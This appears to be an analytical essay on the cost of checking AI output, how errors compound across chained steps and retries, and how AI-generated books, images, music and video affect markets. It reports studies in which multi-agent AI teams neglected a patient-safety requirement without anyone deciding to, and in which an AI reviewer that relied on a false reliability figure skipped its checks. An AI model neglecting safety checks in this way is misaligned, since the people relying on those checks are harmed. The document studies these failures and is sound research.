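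The result assumes that each draft has at most one defect that matters, repairs introduce no new defects, and the checker never raises a false alarm. It also assumes that the worker knows the true error rate, accounts for the whole downstream cost and decides in advance how long to check. If the worker instead stops at the first defect, the share that escapes is 0.60% at an error rate of 30% and 0.84% at 2%, so slightly more gets through with a better model. If detection follows a different curve, the logarithmic rule fails and the escape rate drifts. The rule also treats κ as constant, but the airport research suggests that people find defects more slowly when defects are rare. Some checks can also be completed, such as comparing all nine figures in a table with their sources. Lijo hasn't tested the prediction on people.

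Deciding to stop checking also takes a lot of checking, because a buyer has to estimate the error rate from audited drafts. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.85%, a buyer needs 352 audited drafts of the same kind of work, all without a defect. If the true rate were exactly 0.85%, the chance of a clean run that long would be (1 − 0.0085)^352, or about 5%. At fifteen minutes each, the audits take 88 hours. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5%, which is good enough to leave unchecked, has only a 17% chance of passing. The number of clean audits needed is roughly 3 ÷ q†, so a threshold of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

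### Trusting a model too much

Few workers know a model's true error rate. Suppose a worker believes it is 1% when it is really 10%. In Lijo's example, this worker checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. The shorter check and the skipped repairs cut the measured time by about 12 minutes per draft. But 8.5% of drafts now go out with a defect, ten times as many as with the longer check. Once the time lost later to those defects is included, the worker has lost 33.5 minutes per draft.

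If the worker underestimates the error rate by a factor of m and still does some checking, the loss in total minutes is

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

Too much suspicion wastes far less time than too much trust. A worker who assumes that every draft is defective, when 10% are, loses only seven minutes per draft. But a manager who measures only how quickly people hand in their work will see the trusting worker as more productive.

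Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer in a set of experiments totalling 540 sessions. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked briefs that each gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, taken from quarterly filings published after the models' training cutoff. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs, such as a number from an earlier period or another company. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

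When the reviewer had access to the true error rate, it checked either everything or nothing in 96% of reviews, a cruder approach than the theory recommends. At an error rate of 2% it usually checked nothing, and at 10% or more it always checked everything.

Lijo then gave the model 40 briefs with an error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. In 29 of the 40 reviews, the model looked up nothing, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When it had the true rate, no wrong figure got through. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the errors that got through added 135 minutes. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

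At a 3% error rate, the reviewer's instructions made skipping the check the right decision, because the lookups would take 27 minutes and the expected loss from skipping them was 18 minutes. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI reviewers are gullible by nature. It shows how much damage a wrong reliability figure can do in a pipeline that acts on it, and firms often take such figures from a vendor or from tests on different work.

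Lijo tested only one reviewer model, on one kind of task and with planted errors, which may be easier to find than natural ones. He meant to compare planted and natural errors, but Claude Haiku 5.5, which wrote the ordinary drafts, made no mistakes in 140 briefs. Sonnet reviewed 20 of those briefs and found nothing to correct, and this cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write them alone.

### When a firm is better off not checking

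Lijo's worker counts all the time lost to an escaped defect, whoever loses it. A firm that passes most of that loss on to its clients has less reason to check. If the firm loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, the error rate above which checking saves it time rises from 0.85% to 10% (5 ÷ 50). With a model that gets 8% of drafts wrong, the firm therefore loses the least time by checking nothing. Its clients then lose 4,320 minutes per 100 drafts. About 11 minutes of checking per draft would have prevented nearly nine-tenths of that loss.

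Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of automating tasks across the economy to keep falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the results stays tied to human time and to how long mistakes take to show up. They expect this to widen the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check. Firms that deploy unchecked systems keep the gains while others bear much of the risk, so deploying them becomes "privately rational". They point out that the first widely used AI products produced output that people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code.

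They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing the routine version of it, so firms that automate junior jobs will have fewer experienced staff later. Their main proposal for governments is to make firms liable for the harm. In the example, a rule that made the firm bear all 600 minutes would bring its threshold back to 0.85%.

This argument is theoretical, and its key premise is that checking can't get cheaper nearly as fast as making. Measurements in *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seem to support that premise. Seven models wrote deliberately false or misleading news articles, and an AI agent fact-checked them. Writing an article cost 1.45 cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about twelve times as much. Web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost. Checking cost 169 times as much as writing for Grok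 4.1 Fast, the cheapest model to write with, and 3.6 times as much for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive.

These ratios are of limited use to a buyer. The highest ones mainly reflect how little the cheapest models cost, and 18 cents is only 21 seconds of pay for a worker earning $30 an hour. The figures come from a single period, so they can't show which cost is falling faster. A more serious problem is that the agent could only search the public web, so the 18 cents was spent even on some claims that only an expert or private data could settle.

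### Cheap checks and shared blind spots

Some checks take almost no effort to repeat. A programmer can write a test once and run it after every change to the code. For the app that tracks returned goods, a test could enter one return and confirm that exactly one refund appears. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and this one would miss a bug that counts a refund twice only when a customer sends back two items in one parcel.

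GDPval describes an easy check that worked. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers told the model to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting them. The squares disappeared, and the share of slide files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The new instructions and some changes to the agent's tools together raised the win rate by about 5 percentage points. Anyone could see these faults on the page, so the result is little evidence that such a check would catch wrong numbers.

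*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) proposes that scientists publish a map of each paper's claims, evidence and assumptions next to the text. The idea is borrowed from mathematicians who use Lean, a proof checker that mechanically tests every step of a proof. They break a long theorem into small claims that different people can work on separately. A paper's author would make the map once, and every later reader would save time. No program can prove that an experiment supports its conclusion, so Ma aims only to make papers easier to inspect. A consultancy could do something similar by linking each figure in a brief to the page it came from.

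The cheapest way to check everything else is to ask another AI system. Catalini and colleagues argue that this creates false confidence because AI systems share blind spots. Suppose 5% of drafts have a defect and the AI reviewer misses one defect in ten. If its misses are unrelated to the drafting model's errors, 0.5% of drafts go out with a defect. But if 40% of the defects come from errors that both models make, the reviewer passes all of those plus a tenth of the rest, and 2.3% of drafts go out with a defect. The buyer can't tell from the reviewer's approvals which rate applies.

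Ma has other reasons to doubt that better AI checkers will be enough. Someone who profits from volume, such as a company that sells fake research papers, can keep using cheap, unreliable models however good the best ones become. A better generator also lets one person produce many more plausible papers, while a checker still has to go through each one separately.

Putting a person in charge of the AI reviewer may not solve the problem either. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged AI answers that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. People who worked alone were right 62.5% of the time, and those with an AI assistant did about as well, at 61.7% or 64.5% depending on the assistant. But where the AI was wrong, people caught 36.7% of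 the errors alone and only 20.6% with help. The overall scores stayed similar because people with help did better where the AI was right.

An AI reviewer is probably more useful when it can consult outside information. Ma cites research which found that language models can't reliably find errors in their own reasoning without outside feedback. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer could open the companies' filings. In the over-trust tests, it corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error, and it missed errors only in briefs where it never looked up such a line.

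## What happens when imperfect outputs are combined

Having one model review another's draft combines two imperfect outputs. Companies often combine many more, and the result depends on how they combine them. Suppose a model produces ten outputs, each with a 95% chance of being right. If they are ten steps of a sales forecast, each using the previous step's result, the forecast has only about a 60% chance of being right. If they are ten attempts at the same spreadsheet formula, at least one will almost certainly work, but somebody has to find out which. If they describe ten different products, the shop can expect nine or ten good descriptions, and a bad one doesn't affect the others.

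### Steps that build on each other

When every step has to succeed, and an error in one step makes an error in another no more or less likely, the chance of overall success is the product of the steps' chances. It falls quickly as the chain gets longer:

| Steps | Each step 95% reliable | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on this product. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Without capital, expected output in Kremer's model is

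E(y) = n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly, and each q is the average share of the product's full value that one worker's performance preserves. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty or one who takes 5% off the value of every product. After ten such steps, the average product has about 60% of its full value in either case. If each worker ruins one product in twenty, about 60% of the products are perfect and the rest are worthless, so a final inspection can separate them. Inspection can't do this when each worker takes 5% off every product, because all the products have lost the same 40% or so of their value.

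Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre copywriters can't do the work of a good one. In his model, improving one step is worth more when the other steps are good. Raising the reliability of one step of ten from 95% to 99% adds 3.7 percentage points to the chance of success if the other nine are 99% reliable, but only half a point if they are 80% reliable. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work in the same firms. By the same reasoning, a careful firm gains more than a careless one from paying for a better model, and loses more by using a bad one.

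In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add a machine that takes over some tasks and a worker who spends the freed time on the rest. Suppose a worker has two hours for two tasks and reaches a quality of 0.8 on each, so the product has a quality of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A machine does the first task at only 0.75, but the worker can then spend both hours on the second and reach 0.9, which raises the product's quality to 0.675. The firm gains even though the machine is worse than the worker at the task it takes over. If the firm instead fills the freed hour with other work, quality drops to 0.60. Gans and Goldfarb also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together before any of the automation is profitable.

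### Where to put the checks

Checking reduces the way errors compound across steps if somebody can redo the failed step. In the ten-step chain where each step succeeds 95% of the time, suppose a check after each step catches nine failures in ten and the model gets one more try. Each step then succeeds 99.3% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 93% of the time, up from 60%.

A check is useful even when nobody can repair the failure, because it prevents further work from being wasted. In Kremer's example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the figure was acceptable. The best worker comes last because a late mistake destroys the most work. A firm that uses both cheap and expensive models might likewise use the expensive ones last, provided that it can catch early mistakes before the later steps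 begin.

Human checks are expensive, so a firm won't want one after every step. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, consider a chain of AI steps in which a person checks only the final output and reruns the whole chain if it fails. If one round of instructions and checking takes t minutes, the expected human time is

t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success. Checking only the final result, and redoing all ten steps until it passes, takes 1.7 checks on average. Checking after every step, and repeating each step until it succeeds, takes 10.5. If all checks take equally long, checking only at the end takes less checking time unless the steps' reliability falls below about 77%.

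Letting AI run a whole chain of steps can save time even if it does one of them badly. In one example, AI succeeds at the middle step of three only 30% of the time, and a person does that step in less time. Assigning each step to whoever does it faster takes 35.4 units of time. Letting AI run all three steps takes 15.6, although about three attempts in four fail. The saving comes from the first step, which AI does reliably but which takes 25 units to do by hand or to check. A person who took over the middle step would have to do one or the other.

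The order of the steps also affects the cost. Demirer and colleagues consider a process with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI and costs 28 units. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, AI can do both with a single check, and the cost falls to about 24.

These results assume that the final check never misses a fault and takes the same time however many steps it covers. This is hard to believe when the AI also fetched the data for a report, because a reader can't tell from a tidy chart that the figures are last year's. If the final check in the three-step example took twice as long, the chain would total about 31 units, only 12% less than the step-by-step plan.

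An AI reviewer inside the chain costs less than a person. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers six correct changes to programs and six versions with a planted fault. A single specialist reviewer stopped all six faulty changes, passed all six correct ones and halved the number of test runs. A panel of specialists also stopped every fault, but it rejected two correct changes over possible slowdowns that nobody had measured. The sample is tiny, so even a reviewer that misses a third of all faults would catch all six about 9% of the time.

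### Why a passed spot check means less in a long document

A report is also a chain if one false claim can spoil it. Reviewers often check a few claims and accept the whole if those are right. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much confidence such a pass deserves. A document has n claims, and an unreliable document contains f false ones. The reviewer checks b claims at random. An unreliable document passes if the reviewer happens to pick only true claims, which has the probability

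u = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims out of n. If p is the share of documents that are reliable, then by Bayes' rule

Pr(reliable, given a pass) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × u)

Suppose that half of all documents are reliable, that the others contain two false claims each, and that a reviewer checks five claims at random and passes the document if all five are true. If each document has 10 claims, an unreliable one passes 22% of the time, and a document that passes is 82% likely to be reliable. If each has 80 claims, an unreliable one passes 88% of the time, and a document that passes is only 53% likely to be reliable, up from 50% before the check. To be 80% confident in a document that passes, the reviewer has to check 5 claims if it has 10, and 40 if it has 80.

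Bańka and Chudziak also say that a reviewer should accept a document when the probability that it is reliable is at least L ÷ (V + L), where V is the value of a reliable document and L is the loss from an unreliable one. For a market brief that earns $1,000 if it is reliable and loses $4,000 if it isn't, that threshold is 80%. After five checks, the ten-claim brief meets it but the eighty-claim brief doesn't. A supplier whose pay depends on passing the check could therefore gain by adding true but useless statements.

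The effect is strong because the number of false claims stays at two as the document grows. If one claim in five is false at any length instead, confidence falls only from 82% to 76%. The model also assumes that long documents are as likely to be reliable as short ones. But if each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, 90% of ten-claim documents contain no false claims, compared with 45% of eighty-claim documents.

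Bańka and Chudziak assembled documents from claims that public datasets had already labelled, then drew claims at random and looked up the labels, so their experiments confirm little beyond the arithmetic. A reviewer who knows the subject can do better than random sampling by first checking the figures the client will act on.

### When every part works and the whole doesn't

A product can fail because nobody examined it as a whole. The O-ring model doesn't cover this, because in the O-ring model, every failure comes from a part. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but the researchers had deliberately made it impossible to do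 both. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model.

With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. A buyer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well its model works alone or how a team did on another task.

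Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients or to try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but the explanation worked less well for the news task. The behaviours were also counted by an AI model that was given both the agents' logs and the outcome of each run, which may have biased the counts.

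Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what the whole system had to achieve, and to make one agent responsible for safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agent's level. On the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

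The teams' programs missed more patients but were also cheaper as a result. This shifted the trade-off between missed patients and cost a long way, though no one had decided that it should. A company that divides a job among agents runs a similar risk whenever it sets requirements for the finished product but gives instructions only for the parts.

### Many tries and an imperfect checker

When a buyer needs only one good output, extra tries seem to make up for a weak model. If each try has an independent 20% chance of success, ten tries have an 89% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.8^10). The buyer still has to pick it out. Suppose a checker passes every good output and, by mistake, a share e of the bad ones. With p for the chance that a try succeeds,

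share of accepted outputs that are good = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × e)

If a check passes every good output and 10% of bad ones, 71% of accepted outputs are good when each try has a 20% chance of producing a good output, but only 34% are when that chance is 5%. Allowing more tries doesn't change these shares. Over 1,000 tasks with one try each and a 20% chance of a good output, the buyer accepts 200 good outputs and 80 bad ones. With up to ten tries per task, stopping at the first output that passes, the buyer accepts 688 good ones and 275 bad ones.

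In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested models that are now old on programming problems. They let a model write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on that program. One program was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models wrote more faulty programs that passed the ordinary tests, and some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

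In practice, the share of accepted outputs that are bad rises with more tries, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on easy tasks and 2% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each and the same checker. After one try per task, 22% of the accepted outputs are bad. After up to ten tries, 40% are bad, because by then the easy tasks are finished and most of the newly accepted outputs are wrong answers to hard ones. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free.

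Later work found similar problems elsewhere. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2025 follow-up, found that the gap between automatic and human grading persisted however many solutions the models produced, and that false positives were more common on harder problems. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines firms that release some AI answers without review. Extra rounds of work give a firm more answers to release, but if those answers are less accurate, the firm's error rate moves closer to the allowed limit. When the distance to that limit halves, the paper's guarantee that the release rule is safe requires roughly four times as many expert evaluations.

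A better checker helps more than extra tries. If it passes 1% of bad outputs instead of 10%, the share of accepted outputs that are good rises from 71% to 96% when 20% of attempts succeed, and from 34% to 84% when 5% do. Stroebl and colleagues found that a minority of problems with poor tests caused most of the trouble, so a firm might need to improve only a few tests. Proof checkers are the exception because they accept no invalid proof, so a mathematician can discard any number of failed attempts, though someone still has to check that the theorem in the file is the intended one.

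### Why ten copies of a model aren't ten opinions

The 89% figure depends on each try failing independently, but a model that misreads a picture once will often misread it again. *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), shows how much this matters. It has 544 short questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families of four closely related questions. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question and estimated how often a model would be right on one try, at least once in four tries, and on all sixteen tries at a family, four per question.

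The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but on average they got all sixteen right in only 86% of families. Three of the 18 models show how little retrying helped:

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | The same, if failures were independent | All sixteen right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | over 99.9% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | over 99.9% | 73.7% |
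| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 99.0% | 18.6% |

Giving Astra four tries raised its score by a tenth of a point, because it nearly always failed on the same few questions. This clustering makes retries less useful but long runs more reliable. If the five best models had failed independently at the same rate on every question, they would have got all sixteen right only about 60% of the time.

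Shared errors also make voting less reliable. Nine independent voters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 98% of the time. But suppose the voters are copies of one model that is always wrong on 15% of questions and right 94% of the time on the rest. Each copy is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 85% of the time, because the copies are unanimously wrong on the other 15% of questions.

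Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, though the models rarely failed the other three. Changing the question may help more. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, which differed in details such as names or layout. A buyer who can afford four tries might therefore do better asking the question in four different ways than repeating it, though Kelly and colleagues didn't test this.

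The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail at easy work because it includes only questions that at least one model got wrong. More than half of the questions include a picture, and misread pictures account for 73% of the wrong answers. People working without tools correctly answered 91% of the questions they were given.

### Items that people use separately

Errors don't multiply when people use each item on its own. If a good item is worth v, a dud costs c and a share p of the items are good, then N items are worth

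N × (p × v − (1 − p) × c)

Suppose a true description of a slow-selling product brings the online shop $2 in extra sales and a false one costs it $5. If 3% are false, 1,000 descriptions are worth $1,790, and 2,000 are worth twice that. The shop would gain as long as fewer than about 29% were false. The same kind of calculation works for a seller of cheap AI-written books.

Correlated errors don't change this average, but they do change the risk. If each of 2,000 descriptions has an independent 3% chance of being false, the shop will nearly always have between 45 and 75 false ones. If all the errors have one cause, such as a mislabelled column in the supplier's file, there is a 97% chance that no descriptions are false and a 3% chance that all 2,000 are. An error of that kind is at least easy to find, because checking any one description against the product exposes it. When the errors are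 independent, a sample of 20 descriptions has only a 46% chance of including one.

### When a stack is worth more than its parts

The steps of a forecast are worth almost nothing on their own, so chaining them together adds value whenever the finished forecast is worth more than the steps and checks cost. Checks between the steps make that more likely if they catch faults while repairs are still cheap. But these checks only compare each step with its instructions, so if the manager agent has divided the job badly, every step can pass and the product can still fail. Once programmers have built on flawed code, correcting it also means changing their work.

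Retrying until an output passes a check saves money when the good outputs accepted save more than the bad ones cost. With a 20% success rate and a checker that passes every good output and 10% of bad ones, the buyer accepts 2.5 good outputs for each bad one. If a good output saves $100, a bad one can cost up to $250 before the buyer loses money. At a 5% success rate, that limit falls to about $53. Buyers seldom know either rate, and they tend to measure them on tasks whose answers they already have. Those tasks are probably easier than the ones they need help with.

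Several opinions are better than one if they contain different errors, and a person and a model may differ more than two models do. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to get right the kinds of question that people most often got wrong. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects. But the person has to form an opinion before seeing the model's. In the experiment by Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, people with an AI assistant caught fewer of an AI's errors than people who worked alone.

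The value of separate items adds up as long as users can ignore the bad ones. This is easy for a customer looking up one product, but much harder for someone who has to search the whole collection. If one item in ten is useful and each takes a minute to judge, finding a useful item takes ten minutes on average, and whoever produced the collection doesn't have to spend that time. A customer who finds one false product description may also stop believing the true ones.

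## Cheap books, music and video: who buys, and whether they displace better work

Books, songs and pictures are separate items, like product descriptions, so a bad one doesn't make the others worse. But their makers compete for the same readers and listeners, and cheap items can take sales from better ones even though everyone is free to ignore them. These markets provide some of the clearest evidence of what buyers accept at a low price, because researchers can count what sellers offer and what people choose.

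### Wants too small to repay a writer

Kommers and colleagues argue that AI can serve audiences too small to pay a writer. Suppose only 100 people would ever want a walking guide to a certain valley, and each would pay $10. A writer who needs $3,000 can't afford to write it, because sales would bring in at most $1,000. An AI guide that costs $20 to make covers its costs after ten sales at $2. The argument draws on what economists call optimum product diversity, the balance between what one more variety is worth to consumers and what it costs to produce.

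Buyers also differ in what they will pay for quality. Suppose a busier valley has a well-edited guide that sells for $10 and is worth $15 to Ana and $6 to Ben. Then an AI guide appears for $2, worth $5 to Ana and $4 to Ben. Ana still buys the edited guide, because she gains $5 from it and would gain only $3 from the AI guide. Ben, who used to buy nothing, buys the AI guide and gains $2, and nobody is worse off. But if a better model makes the AI guide worth $8 to Ana, she switches, because she now gains $6 from it, even though the edited guide is still worth nearly twice as much to her. If enough readers do the same, the writer gives up, and readers who still prefer the edited guide can no longer get a new edition.

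The case for cheap production is stronger when nobody can predict which books will succeed. Suppose one in 10 human-written books finds a readership, and one in 25 AI books does. If 1,000 human-written books come out in a month, 100 succeed. Adding 2,000 AI books raises the total to 180, even though the overall success rate drops from 10% to 6%.

### Three times as many books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, looked for this pattern on Amazon. They counted new English-language ebooks monthly in 30 categories and drew a random sample of about 331,000 from the ten million that appeared between 2020 and 2025. They estimated each book's readership from its number of customer ratings, a measure they had compared with sales data. For about 48,000 of the books, they ran a 1,000-word preview through Pangram Labs' AI detector.

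Monthly book releases rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, and travel books increased ninefold. Almost no books contained detectable AI text before 2023, but the share reached 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. If AI books accounted for all the growth, they would make up two-thirds of the total, which is consistent with the detected share. Amazon said its internal metrics didn't show an increase on that scale but wouldn't share its figures, according to a press article quoted by FlowingData.

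AI books got 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Much of this gap arises because authors whose books get fewer ratings use AI more. In eight narrow categories that Reimers and Waldfogel examined more closely, AI books from 2023 got 89% fewer ratings than other books, but only 35% fewer than other books by the same author. Authors who had published before 2023 used AI in about 10% of their later books, while newcomers used it in more than 40% of theirs. The more successful established authors used it least.

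The average new book therefore found fewer readers, but the number of moderately successful books rose. In categories that grew faster, the 300th most popular new book of the month did better than before, while the top 200 did not. This fits the argument for making many cheap attempts, except that the extra books produced no better bestsellers.

Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how much AI books added to consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to buyers beyond the price they pay. They used a standard model of how people choose between products to compare the surplus from all of a year's new books with the surplus from only those with no detected AI text. AI books raised the surplus by 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers substitute one book for another.

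These percentages come from the May 2026 revision. The first version compared books from before and after language models arrived, without separating AI books from the rest. According to NBER's summary of that version, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), surplus would have dropped by 13% if the number of books had stayed the same while their average quality fell. With the actual increase in releases, surplus rose by about 5%, and at the peak rate of release it would have risen by about 10%. The abstract of another revision, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, gives no percentage and describes the gain as "only modestly" positive.

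The change of method matters because only the first comparison could have come out negative. The May model assumes that readers can ignore books they don't want without spending time sorting through them, so an additional book can never make them worse off. It also assumes that human authors would have written the same books if AI hadn't existed. The 7% is therefore best read as the gain before subtracting readers' sorting time and any loss of human-written books.

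### More books, less money for each

Reimers and Waldfogel also tested whether AI had driven out established writers. They followed writers who debuted between 2010 and 2022, allowing for the usual decline in output as careers get longer. Releases by these writers held steady until the middle of 2023 and rose from 2024. The retitled revision adds that these writers kept up their output of books without AI text. But a writer can publish more and still earn less. One who went from two books a year earning $5,000 each to three earning $3,000 each would make $1,000 less a year.

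In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured revenue for 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. None of the novels disclosed whether it contained AI text, so they ran the full text of each through Pangram's detector. They then matched each novel to its daily Amazon sales from a large publisher's data. Novels with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles but earned only 11.3% of the revenue in their launch periods. Their share of current sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

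Some of these books sold very well. The most successful earned $643,000 from 80,431 sales, before Amazon's commission. Its listing didn't mention that the book contained AI text.

Revenue per title fell in the study's sample, but it probably would have fallen even without AI. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles with sales in a quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew only ninefold. The sample contains no books from before 2023, so its first quarter includes only new titles while later quarters include many older ones, and novels tend to sell most when they are new.

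A fairer comparison uses each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. On that measure, revenue per selling title fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres. Among novels with no detected AI text, it fell in seven. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where revenue for these novels rose by 35% per title. AI text appeared latest in that genre and was least common there. This exception makes a general slump in self-publishing a less likely explanation for the declines. Still, genres differ in many other ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their results as associations.

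Part of the decline could also come from human authors publishing more, which Reimers and Waldfogel observed. The two studies are compatible. Readers have more to choose from and established authors are still writing, but each book earns less. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that consumers may benefit from the variety and lower prices, but leave open whether those gains exceed the losses to authors.

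### Stock images with labels

A stock image marketplace offers stronger evidence about cause and effect because it allowed AI images in some of its markets and banned them from others. Its customers are mostly businesses, bloggers and journalists who pay a monthly subscription. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images, and it began doing so six months later, but for legal reasons it continued to ban them from searches involving brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) used those searches as a comparison group.

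Where the platform allowed AI images, the number of new images per month rose by about 119%. Sales rose by 39% according to the paper's summary, or by about 48% if its logarithmic estimate is converted to a percentage in the usual way. Sales of images made without AI fell by roughly 32%, and the number of artists supplying them fell by 22%. Businesses were willing to license AI images, but many did so instead of licensing images made without AI.

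Sales grew proportionally more in niche markets, where customers had had less choice, which supports the argument about product diversity. But niches were also where production shifted almost completely to AI, so artists who specialise in unusual subjects may have the most to fear from it.

Fewer of the artists who worked without AI left the markets for pictures of people than left other markets. The platform requires a signed release from anyone who appears in an image, and Goldberg and Lam think this may help such artists set their work apart. They measured quality by using an image's content to predict how well it would sell. On that measure, the images still made without AI improved slightly, which suggests that the weaker artists left first.

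The artists who remain may also lower their standards, so better work can disappear even if no illustrator loses a job. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with professional illustrators in which AI sped up the early stages of a picture but made further effort less rewarding. Many of the illustrators stopped sooner and accepted a worse final picture to save time.

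### Listeners, advertisers and bots

Most of the money in the book and image markets comes from people who chose the product, but this is much less true of music streaming. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, meaning they came from attempts to collect royalties, not from real listeners.

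If 85% of the streams of AI tracks are fake, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. The fake streams can still take money from other musicians. If a service divides $1 million among 100 million streams, and 1.7 million of those come from undetected bots, $17,000 goes to people whose music nobody played. This fraud works with tracks of any quality, and a fraudster with thousands of them can spread the fake plays thinly enough that no single track attracts attention.

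Deezer's low listening figures for AI tracks may understate demand, because the service labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. It had excluded more than 42 million by October 2026.

Video makers earn most of their income from advertising, and a single hit can make a whole channel profitable. Suppose a channel produces 200 videos for $1 each and earns 30 cents per 1,000 views. If 199 of the videos get 500 views each, they earn about $30 in total. If the other gets two million views, it earns $600, and the channel makes a profit of about $430 even though 199 of its videos lost money.

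There is little direct evidence about what viewers think of AI video. EMARKETER's *Creators scale output with AI as consumers remain indifferent* describes a survey for Adobe Express in which 71% of US creators had used AI to generate or edit video. Among consumers, 31% had noticed AI and didn't mind it, and 23% hadn't noticed it. Adobe sells AI video tools, and the survey combines editing help with fully generated video, so it provides little evidence of what mass-produced channels earn or how their viewers feel.

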